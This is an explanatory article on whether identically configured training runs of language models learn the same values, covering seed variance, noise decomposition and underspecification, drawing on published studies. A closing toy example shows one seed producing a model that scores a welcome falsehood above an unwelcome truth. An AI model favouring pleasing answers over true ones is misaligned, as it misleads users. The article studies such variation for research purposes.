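# Do identically configured training runs learn the same values, and can the variation be predicted in advance?

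## What counts as a difference in learned values between two runs?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which are set by a training procedure. The procedure feeds the network examples, scores its output against an objective, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many times. A training run is one complete execution of this procedure and produces one model.

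Developers usually train a language model in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The resulting base model continues a passage fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then use post-training to turn the base model into an assistant and to shape what it will refuse, recommend or argue for. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three common post-training methods in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate demonstrations. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples several answers to the same question, a reward function scores them,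 and training favours the answers that score higher than the others in their group.

Training software draws the initial weights at random, shuffles the examples, and, in reinforcement learning, samples the answers that it then scores. It derives all these pseudo-random choices from a starting number called the random seed, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end with different weights. They may also end with different values. This matters to anyone who relies on safety evidence, because a developer releases the model from one run, while much of what researchers know about a training method comes from other runs.

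### What an identical configuration fixes

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, defines a configuration as everything a training pipeline needs apart from the random seed. For a language model, that means the data, the objective, the architecture, the order of stages, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data). Seed-level variation is the difference between runs that share a configuration.

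Pretraining is expensive, so researchers who repeat a post-training run normally start each repetition from the same base model. The variation they measure therefore comes only from post-training. Repeating the whole pipeline from scratch could produce more variation, but repeating only post-training cannot show how much more.

The word "seed" can also mean a sampling seed, which causes confusion. A finished model usually answers by sampling from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question, and the sampling seed controls which answer comes out. Varying the sampling seed only shows how much one model's answers vary, so measuring how much two models differ requires varying the training seed.

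Comparisons between released models do not isolate the variation between identically configured runs either. One company's assistant may be more cautious than another's, but the two differ in data, architecture, objective and seed, so outsiders cannot tell how much a second run of either recipe would have changed the gap.

### Do measured tendencies deserve the name "values"?

A value profile is a model's set of measured tendencies across situations that call for a choice between goals, opinions or norms. It can be a single number. Liu and colleagues took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and counted how often the model's answer matched each majority. Their agreement score is the number of matches with the first group divided by the number of matches with either group. A score of 0.5 means the model matched both groups equally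 often, and 1 means every match was with the first group.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used a richer profile in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They described each of ten models by ten numbers, one for each value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values (security, benevolence, power and so on). They built each profile twice, once from a standard questionnaire and once from the model's choices among possible actions in 3,000 everyday dilemmas drawn from Reddit. The two versions agreed poorly, with an average correlation of 0.32.

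Results like this add to a dispute over what such tests measure. Tests designed for people assume that the person taking them has beliefs, desires and a continuing sense of self, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that language models have none of these in any obvious sense. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) draws on economics, where researchers can check what people say they would pay against what they do pay. That check requires a respondent with something at stake, and the paper finds no direct equivalent for a language model. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, lists assumptions that survey-based tests of cultural alignment often leave unexamined. These include stability, meaning that the result reflects the model rather than the design of the test, and extrapolability, meaning that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others.

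The match between questionnaire answers and conduct is weak in people too. Huang and colleagues gave 47 people the same two tests and found a correlation of only 0.41. If such a gap disqualified a model from having values, it would disqualify most people as well. But the gap does rule out using survey answers as a stand-in for behaviour. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, reached a similar result with 56 values and 132 combinations of country and social topic. Their measure of agreement between stated inclination and chosen action, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about 0.18 for the lowest-scoring model to 0.56 for the highest. They treat "values" and "actions" as operational constructs and make no claim about an inner life.

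Part of the gap between a model's stated priorities and its choices in dilemmas comes from how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) tested 24 models and varied whether they could answer "equal preference" or "depends". When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side in both settings, the rank correlation between its stated priorities and its choices was about 0.2. Allowing neutral answers for the stated priorities raised the correlation to about 0.7. When neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few decisive choices remained to rank. A forced choice can make a model seem to have a clear preference when it has a weak one or none, so two training runs could appear to differ on a question where neither has a settled tendency.

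Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a model's choice in an imaginary dilemma, such as whether to divert a trolley, is only a statement, because the model never has to act on it. In their experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to carry out the one they chose, so the choice had a real, though modest, consequence. Models picked the shorter version of a task more readily when the work was tedious (sorting, unit conversion) than when it was creative.

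In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 records of models carrying out tasks with tools, and extracted six stable behavioural factors from a filtered sample. The factors barely correlated with the models' self-reported personality scores (0.11 on average, ignoring sign). Of the kinds of evidence covered here, this is the closest to what a deployed system does. But the factors have names such as "planful" and "talkative" and describe a working style, so they are further from what most people would call values than the other measures are.

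We can define values by behaviour without resolving these issues. Wang and colleagues use "preference" for a disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether the system has experiences or feelings. Similarly, two training runs differ in values if, in the same situations and under the same conditions, they make particular choices at rates that differ by more than measurement error can explain. Survey answers count as behaviour under this definition, but they only show how a model behaves in surveys, so claims about how it behaves as an agent need evidence from models acting as agents.

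The definition has two limitations. A run may choose a harmful option because it misread the question, and we can't tell from the tally alone whether the choice reflects a mistake or a preference. Two runs can also match on every test but behave differently on untested inputs. This is a consequence of underspecification, in which several different models fit the training data equally well.

Whether two runs appear to differ also depends on the measure. Huang and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between the dilemma profiles of every pair of models, although the ten models came from ten different developers. Wang and colleagues used narrower categories and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 for preferences over question types and roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for preferences over occupational tasks. Since correlations between broad averages can't separate models from different companies,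 they are unlikely to separate runs that differ only in their random seed. Correlation also ignores differences in magnitude, so a run that gives misaligned answers twice as often as its sibling on every topic would correlate with it perfectly. Comparing the rates of specific behaviours directly is more informative.

### Four things to forecast

People who ask whether learned values are predictable may be asking any of four questions, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

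- **The average profile.** What would this configuration produce on average over many seeds?
- **The spread.** How far apart would those runs lie, and how often would one cross some line that matters?
- **A given seed, before training.** What will the run with seed 43 look like?
- **A run already begun.** Given the measurements so far, where will this run end?

A developer can accurately forecast the average across runs without being able to predict any particular run. Suppose a developer correctly predicts that an average of 12 percent of answers will be misaligned, meaning that a grader judges them harmful or contrary to the developer's intentions. The run the developer ships may still produce 20 percent. With a forecast of the spread between runs, the developer can estimate how likely that is, which is enough to decide how many runs to train or how much to test each one.

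The obvious baseline for forecasting a single run is to predict the configuration's average for every seed. The typical error of this baseline is, by definition, the standard deviation between runs, so a method for predicting a particular seed's outcome must have a smaller error than that. The same baseline applies to a run already under way, and early measurements are useful only to the extent that they reduce the error below that standard deviation.

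### Separating runs from noise

Suppose a researcher trains several models from one configuration, tests each, and finds different scores. Some of that variation would have appeared even if the models had been identical. If the sources of error are independent of each other and of the runs, their variances add:

observed variance = between-run variance + sampling noise + evaluation noise

Between-run variance is the part of the measured variation that comes from differences between the models themselves. Sampling noise arises because each model gives a limited number of answers. Evaluation noise comes from arbitrary features of the test, such as the prompt's wording, the order of the answer options or the grader's judgement.

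In a hypothetical example, five runs of one configuration each give 400 answers, of which 8, 11, 9, 20 and 12 percent are misaligned. The mean is 12 percent. The squared deviations from it add up to 90, and dividing by four (one less than the number of runs) gives a variance of 22.5 and a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points.

If answers are independent, sampling noise gives a rate *p* measured on 400 answers a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/400, which averages about 2.6 squared points over the five runs. Subtracting this from the observed variance leaves 19.9 squared points, so the standard deviation between runs is about 4.5 points. If the five models were identical, sampling noise would produce a spread as wide as the observed one less than once in 100,000 experiments.

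But the finding depends almost entirely on the run at 20 percent. Without it, the remaining rates of 8, 11, 9 and 12 percent have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and identical models would vary at least that much about one time in five. Collecting 4,000 answers per run instead of 400 would reduce the sampling error of each rate from 1.6 points to 0.5, but it would provide no information about how a sixth run would turn out.

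The coin-flip calculation leaves out evaluation noise. If changes in wording moved each run's rate independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, accounting for this would lower the between-run figure from 4.5 to about 4.0. Wordings distort this figure only if they affect some runs more than others, because a wording that raises every run's rate by the same amount shifts the average without changing the spread.

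Such noise can be large in tests of values. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from an international values survey to 12 models. They repeated one prompt ten times to measure sampling noise and used 30 versions of the prompt to measure sensitivity to wording. They then added the two standard deviations and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 usable pairs of model and question, or 42 percent. They acknowledge that adding the standard deviations somewhat overstates the combined noise. But sibling runs presumably differ less than these models, which came from different developers, so the same noise would produce a higher ratio.

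Zhao and colleagues ran a related check on agents. For each behavioural feature, they computed the share of variance that lay between models rather than between task records of the same model, and kept features with a share of at least 10 percent. This threshold is low, which shows how much one model's behaviour can vary from task to task. The between-model share cannot be used to estimate between-run variance, because the released models differ in configuration as well as seed.

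### How much of the spread is real: evidence from image classifiers

The most thorough study of this decomposition concerns accuracy and predates the current interest in model values. Jordan, whose paper first circulated as *Calibrated Chaos*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42 percent, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.15 percentage points. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, which looks like a real difference in quality on a benchmark where rival methods often differ by less than one point.

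The differences in score between runs came mostly from which 10,000 photographs happened to be in the test set. Jordan split the test set in half and checked whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The runs in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. He estimated that the standard deviation between runs would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar photographs.

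His version of the decomposition is exact for a test of *n* randomly drawn questions:

expected test-score variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × true between-run variance + (1/*n*) × average variance on a single question

The last term arises because different runs misclassify different photographs. Each photograph has its own probability of being misclassified, and after full training these errors were close to independent. Simulating them as separate biased coin flips gave a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with the observed 0.149.

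Jordan also found that the ordinary binomial formula, which assumes that every question is equally hard, overstated the variance by a factor of about 2.5. The five-run example uses that formula. If all the runs answered the same 400 questions, and some questions were much more likely than others to draw a misaligned answer, then 2.6 is too much to subtract, and the between-run standard deviation is between 4.5 and 4.7 points.

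For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derived a formula that predicts the test-score variance as the average error rate divided by 2*n*, where *n* is the size of the test set. Its predictions matched the measured spread almost perfectly across 511 tasks. The formula predicts spread without repeated training, but that spread is noise, and the formula works because the true between-run variance in those tasks was close to zero.

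Runs differed more when the test images no longer resembled the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 larger classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The true standard deviation between runs was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet test photographs and 0.257 points, more than seven times as large, on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same categories. Among any 50 such runs, we should expect two whose true accuracies on drawings differ by over a point. Accuracy on drawings was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy on ObjectNet, another set of images unlike the training photographs, so there was no general tendency for some runs to handle unfamiliar images better. Jordan could not explain the extra variance.

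Real differences also appeared in some fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. Removing the noise reduced the standard deviation across runs from 0.80 points to 0.21 for the smaller model, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger one.

These figures measure accuracy on photographs, so they don't transfer to honesty or political opinion. But safety tests often put models in situations unlike anything in their training data, and Jordan found that runs with nearly equal ordinary scores genuinely differed under those conditions. A developer therefore shouldn't infer stable values from stable benchmark results across seeds.

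### How little a few runs reveal

Few researchers can train a language model 1,000 times. They commonly use three to five seeds, which support weaker conclusions than the resulting error bars suggest. The table shows what different numbers of runs can establish. The middle column assumes normally distributed results and gives the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation as a multiple of the estimate. The last column applies when none of the runs was bad, and gives the highest rate of bad runs consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence.

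| Runs | Interval for the standard deviation (× estimate) | Bad-run rate still possible after no bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 3% |

For the five hypothetical runs, the table gives a range of 2.8 to 13.6 points for the standard deviation of observed rates. The average is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 6 to 18 percent. The researcher can be confident that the runs differ but knows very little about how much.

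The last column follows from a short calculation. If a fraction *p* of runs turns out badly, the chance that ten runs are all clean is (1 − *p*) to the tenth power. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 26 percent, so ten clean runs are compatible with a recipe that goes wrong a quarter of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in one run in 500 at least once, a developer would need about 1,500 runs.

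The normality assumption may also fail. If most runs cluster together and a minority fall far from them, a standard deviation describes the spread of neither group, and a small sample can miss the minority.

### A noise floor measured in 2026

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, ran into these limits by accident while fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. They had spent weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy between training corpora and recipes. Then they retrained one configuration, a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters, changing only the seed, which controlled the starting values of the added fine-tuning weights and the order of the data. The test questions were fixed, and the model always gave its most probable output, so sampling seeds had no effect.

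Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect the researchers had measured from single runs, and they say it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They put the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark at ±3.4 points and describe training variance as roughly twice as large. That comparison is between spreads in percentage points, so the ratio of two becomes four in the squared units that the decomposition uses.

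They estimate the standard deviation at 4.4 points and report a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They calculate that a proper comparison of two recipes would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe for a 90 percent chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could not train enough seeds for either. They suggest that the results look like an occasional failure, with roughly one run in three scoring about 8 points low. That rate rests on one low run out of three, which is weak evidence, since its 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 91 percent.

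The runs differed in how they answered as well as in how they scored. The low-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41 percent of questions, against 10 and 3 percent for the other two. Changing the seed affected scores most on the logic questions, where the model had to label statements true, false or unknown. In one case, it cut the share of true statements labelled correctly from 84.7 to 17.3 percent without affecting the other two categories. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a shift in the model's default answer from "true" towards "unknown", in which case the drop in accuracy would reflect a change in disposition rather than a loss of ability.

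Other traits were similar across the three runs. All three reasoned in Greek essentially all the time, though a trait at its ceiling has little room to vary. Typical reasoning length is better evidence because it could have varied, yet it stayed between 132 and 152 words. The study did not test values in any ordinary sense, and three runs of one model are too few to establish how large the variation is on any trait. But the same runs differed very little on one measured tendency and widely on another, so between-run variance has to be estimated separately for each trait.

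## How does a change of random seed lead to a different model?

For each of the small updates that make up training, the software takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error on that batch would rise if each weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the error:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient on the current batch

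The learning rate sets the size of each update. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a change to one update also changes the starting point of every later one.

### Where chance enters

Before the first update, the software draws the starting weights at random, usually from a bell curve centred on zero. But when developers fine-tune a base model, nearly all the weights start at the base model's values, and the software randomly draws only those the developers have added.

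The seed determines how the software shuffles the training set before splitting it into batches. Two seeds therefore give different first batches, and because the gradient depends on the examples in the batch, the weights move in different directions from the start. Many training recipes also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each update. The seed determines this selection too, so changing it changes the gradient even when the batch is the same.

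Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness, because the model's own sampled answers become its training data. Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 2 percent of its answers to a prompt, and GRPO samples eight answers per group. About 85 percent of groups will contain no example of the behaviour, so training cannot reward it there. If the behaviour appears by chance early in one run and scores well, training makes it more common in later groups. In supervised fine-tuning, the seed changes the order of the examples but not their content.

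The last source of variation is rounding in computer arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many parallel threads and may combine the partial results in whatever order they finish, so repeating the same sum can give a slightly different result. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003 percent in the output of a single operation in cuDNN, a widely used library for neural networks. No seed controls this variation. Developers can only switch it off, which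 reduces speed by about 15 percent, according to Summers and Dinneen.

### How a small difference grows

A network with a single weight *w* and error (*w*² − 1)²/4 is enough to show the mechanism. The error is lowest at *w* = 1 and *w* = −1, with a hump between them at zero, and its gradient is *w*³ − *w*. Two runs start just on either side of the hump, with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Updates | Run A | Run B | Gap |
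|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | −0.0100 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.0150 | −0.0150 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.0225 | −0.0225 | 0.045 |
| 14 | 0.9996 | −0.9996 | 1.999 |

The gap grows by half with each of the first two updates. After 14 updates, the runs have almost the same error, close to zero, but opposite weights.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, give the general rule that each update multiplies a small gap between two runs by 1 − (learning rate × curvature), where curvature is the rate at which the slope of the error changes. At the top of the hump the curvature is −1, so the multiplier is 1.5. At the bottom of either valley the curvature is 2 and the multiplier is zero. Two runs at 0.98 and 1.00 would therefore be less than 0.001 apart after one update. A nudge that would decide the outcome at the start of training may have no lasting effect if it comes later.

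Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and the curvature differs by direction and changes during training. If the multiplier stayed above one throughout, the gap would grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in real training runs and found none, so the one-weight example explains how runs start to separate but not how fast the gap grows.

### One source of randomness at a time

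Summers and Dinneen measured how much each source contributes. For each source, they trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, giving that source a new value every time and holding the others fixed. In each of another 100 runs, they changed the starting value of one first-layer weight by a single bit, the smallest change a computer can represent (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313).

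| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Photographs on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of photographs | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN arithmetic only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Varying all four sources together gave a standard deviation of 0.26 points, compared with the roughly 0.47 expected if the sources contributed independently and their variances added. Any one source apparently produces nearly the full spread by itself. A developer who fixes the initial weights and the data order but leaves the arithmetic uncontrolled should therefore expect about as much variation as one who fixes nothing.

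Jordan's later work on CIFAR-10 suggests that most of the spread in accuracy comes from the choice of test photographs, so the disagreement column is more informative. Each classifier was right about 90 percent of the time, so two that never made a mistake on the same photograph would have disagreed on about 20 percent of them. Disagreement on 10.6 percent is therefore substantial for models with equal scores.

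Summers and Dinneen followed one pair of runs that differed by a single bit. After one pass through the training data, their accuracies were 0.18 percentage points apart. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three, when one run scored 41.27 percent and the other 30.85. By the end, the scores were nearly equal, at 90.0 and 90.12 percent.

The pattern also held for a small language model, where the one-bit change led two runs to disagree on 17.7 percent of their predictions, against 17.4 percent when every source varied. It was weaker on MNIST, an easy handwritten-digit dataset, where the figures were 0.30 and 0.56 percent. Linear models, which have no hidden layers, did not diverge at all after a one-bit change, but models with one hidden layer did.

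### When in training small changes matter

Kwok and colleagues tested when during training a network is sensitive to a small change in its weights. They trained a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen point, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies to the end with identical batches and deterministic arithmetic, so that no other randomness could separate them. Finally, they measured how far the training error rises along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. A large rise, or barrier, means the copies settled in separate low-error regions.

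At the start of training, nudging one weight by less than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware reliably produced a large barrier. The same nudges had much less effect only 0.5 percent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large nudges, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, produced any barrier.

Summers and Dinneen seem to contradict this. They trained classifiers identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, introduced randomness after that, and still found nearly as much spread in accuracy as when runs differed from the start. But they added fresh randomness at every later update, while Kwok and colleagues applied a single small perturbation. The studies also measured different things, and two networks with no barrier between them can still classify individual photographs differently. Both results are compatible with a process in which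 training settles on a broad region early, while the network's answers to particular inputs can still change until much later.

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network, which Kwok and colleagues found to be orders of magnitude more stable than a randomly initialised one. Longer pretraining generally made their image classifiers more stable still, but it sometimes made language models less stable. When they fine-tuned a version of BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 pretraining steps, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of five tasks. OLMo, a one-billion-parameter model, also became less stable with more pretraining when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Kwok and colleagues suspect overfitting to the pretraining data but did not test that explanation. The models that developers fine-tune today have had very long pretraining, so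 we can't assume they are stable without measuring it.

### Separating initial weights from data order

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much each of two random choices affects a fine-tuned model's score. They fine-tuned BERT with one seed for the initial weights of the added final layer, which holds 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, and another for the order of the data. They trained every combination of 25 initializations and 25 data orders on each of three small tasks, and every combination of 15 and 15 on a larger task, for a total of 2,100 runs.

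The table gives the standard deviation of the validation score, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Same initial weights, data order varies | Same data order, initial weights vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.101 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST) | 0.0028 | 0.0024 | 0.0028 |

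Holding one choice fixed barely narrowed the spread, reducing the variance by roughly 0 to 27 percent depending on the task and the choice. Someone who knew an initialization's average performance could therefore predict a new run's performance only slightly better than by guessing the overall average.

Scores varied far more on the small tasks, partly because some runs failed to learn and did no better than always giving the most common answer. On two of the tasks, this split the scores into two clusters. Picking the best of 625 runs raised BERT's entailment score to 77.3 percent, from the previously published 70.4. Some of that gain is probably luck, since the validation set had only 277 examples.

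Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds are better than others. For every task, the best and worst initializations differed significantly in average score, and so did the best and worst data orders. But the researchers chose these extremes after seeing the results, out of 300 possible pairs for the small tasks and 105 for the large one. A strict correction for that choice would leave only two of the eight comparisons significant: initial weights on the paraphrase task and data order on the sentiment task.

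### Repeating a run does not predict it

Kwok and colleagues trained two networks with the same seeds and deterministic arithmetic, perturbing neither, and the results were identical. In that sense, the seed and configuration together determine everything about the finished model, including whatever values it has. This exact repeatability helps an auditor confirm that a model came from the stated recipe, and it helps a researcher who changes one thing attribute the difference to that change.

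Nobody has a general method for predicting what a given seed will produce that uses less compute than training with that seed, and a developer who has already trained the model can test it directly.

The result for one seed is also a poor guide to the result for the same seed under a slightly different configuration. Removing one document from the data changes the batches, and a new version of a software library may add numbers in a different order. Either change is much larger than the single-bit change that produced nearly the full spread in Summers and Dinneen's experiments. A trial on a small model is also a poor guide to a larger model trained with the same seed, because the larger model needs more initial weights and the software fills them with different numbers.

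A good starting point may sometimes carry over from one task to another if the base model and the new layer's initial weights stay the same. Dodge and colleagues could reuse the same 2,048 initial weights for the new layer on all four of their tasks because each task had two possible answers. One initialization ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. However, they picked it out after seeing the results and did not test it on a fifth task.

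### How different are the finished language models?

Two studies compare language models pretrained from scratch with different seeds. They show how much of a model's behaviour stays the same when the seed changes. All the models are base models, and neither study measures values as choices between goals or norms.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled 50 pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Five runs came from an existing family of models called Pythia, and they trained the other 45 themselves. Every run used the same 300-billion-token collection of English documents, the same settings and 143,000 updates. The seed controlled the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. Because the software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, each seed also produced different sequences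 from the same documents.

At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, with two exceptions. Larger models did better, except on tests that none of the models could do. The models' internal representations of grammar, word meaning and topic also developed similarly across seeds. Most learning took place in the same stretches of training regardless of the seed.

Models trained from different seeds had nearly the same average accuracy but often disagreed on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when the answers are identical. On two science tests, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around update 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by update 10,000, and stayed there. They think the early peak arose because all the models tended to give the same wrong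 answers at first. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer about 62 percent of the time.

The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. To find them, van der Wal and colleagues took the final scores on four tests where every model beat chance, and looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size. They call this a heuristic and say that a formal test would need more tasks. The same two runs also had sudden spikes in training error, which supports treating them as outliers.

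A separate analysis of the weights identified the same two unusual runs, seeds 3 and 4. Van der Wal and colleagues computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and spread, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts a sequence of measurements into a small number of underlying states. The eight ordinary runs moved through five states in order, but seeds 3 and 4 fell back into earlier states. They left the usual sequence long before their test scores dropped.

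The number of checkpoints spent in each state accounted for 99 percent of the variance in final scores at this size. But that fit used only ten runs, two of which lie far from the rest, so it is a poor guide to how well the method would predict new runs. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates, or 84 percent of the run, before it was reliable. Two bad runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate of bad runs anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

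The closest PolyPythias comes to measuring values is a set of gender bias tests, which record how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence or a male word. Scores varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable and that the models' real biases differ less than the scores do. They did not separate measurement noise from real differences between runs, so their data don't show how much of the variation is real.

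### Which predictions converge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that each model assigns to the next token. They used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at every size and a sample of 4,662 tokens of text. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two models *p* and *q* is the sum over all possible tokens *x* of

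*p*(*x*) × log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

It is zero when the probabilities are identical. If one model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over contexts and pairs of seeds, and found four phases:

- **Up to about update 16**, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token, and the divergence hardly changes.
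- **From 16 to 256**, the models learn how common each token is. They all learn the same frequencies, so they quickly become more alike.
- **From 256 to 2,000**, they begin to use context, and the runs move sharply apart.
- **From 2,000 onwards**, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest mostly stop changing and end about as far apart as they were before training.

Prediction error fell throughout, even while the runs were moving apart. Each model was getting closer to the real distribution of text in its own way, so falling error does not show that two runs are becoming the same model. The last phase began as the models got better at using patterns from earlier in a passage. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that this ability may stabilise training, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

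The models ended up close on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions. They remained further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning. Nouns, verbs and adjectives carry most of what a model recommends or objects to, so the divergence on them could include differences in values. But the measure also counts harmless differences in wording, so it can be high for two models that give the same advice. It can also be low for two models that differ only on a few unusual questions about harm.

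Larger models reconverge faster, which might suggest that variation between seeds shrinks with scale. The trend may be stronger than it looks, because the five seeds include seed 3, one of the two outliers at 410 million parameters, and that run is in four of the ten possible pairs at that size, the largest tested. But 410 million parameters is very small by current standards, and reconvergence in pretraining may not carry over to fine-tuning. The Qwen model that Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned was far larger, and its score still depended heavily on the seed.

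## Why can models with the same test score behave differently on new inputs?

Developers usually check a finished model on a held-out test set, a random sample of the data that they kept out of training. The score measures how well the model handles inputs like the ones it learned from. Two runs can get the same score after learning different rules, as long as those rules give the same answers on that kind of input.

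D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the standard account of this problem. Let F be the set of all models that an architecture can represent, and let R(*f*) be the expected error of model *f* on data like the training data. The models that training could reasonably return form a smaller set:

F\* = { *f* in F : R(*f*) ≤ lowest achievable error + ε }

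Here ε is a small tolerance, so all the models in F\* do about equally well on an ordinary test. Underspecification is a problem when F\* contains two models that give different outputs on another distribution of inputs, such as photographs from a new type of camera. Training responds only to R, so which of the two it produces depends on incidental details, including the random seed.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure. Surgeons often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a classifier trained on photographs of these lesions can learn to rely on the ink. Because the ink predicts cancer in the training data, every well-trained run should learn to rely on it. When the problem is underspecification, runs fail to different degrees, and retraining with new seeds can reveal the differences.

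*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines a degree of underspecification as the volume of the largest set of models with low training error, low validation error and conflicting predictions on out-of-distribution inputs, divided by the volume of F. "Conflicting" must be read loosely, because with only two possible labels, three models can't all contradict each other on nearly every input.

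### Two features that always agree

A hypothetical model with two weights shows how the seed can settle a question that the data leave open. The model learns to score an assistant's answers. Feature *a* is +1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false. Feature *b* is +1 if the user welcomes the answer and −1 if not. In the training data, every answer is either true and welcome, with the label +1, or false and unwelcome, with the label −1. The model computes

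score = *w*ₐ × *a* + *w*ᵦ × *b*

and training minimises half the squared difference between score and label. Since *a* and *b* always match, only the sum of the weights affects the error, and any two weights that add up to 1 are perfect. Both weights have the same gradient, so each update moves them by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes from its random starting value.

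| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights (*w*ₐ, *w*ᵦ) | 0.020, −0.010 | −0.010, 0.020 |
| Final weights | 0.515, 0.485 | 0.485, 0.515 |
| Error on training and test data | 0 | 0 |
| Score for a true but unwelcome answer | +0.03 | −0.03 |
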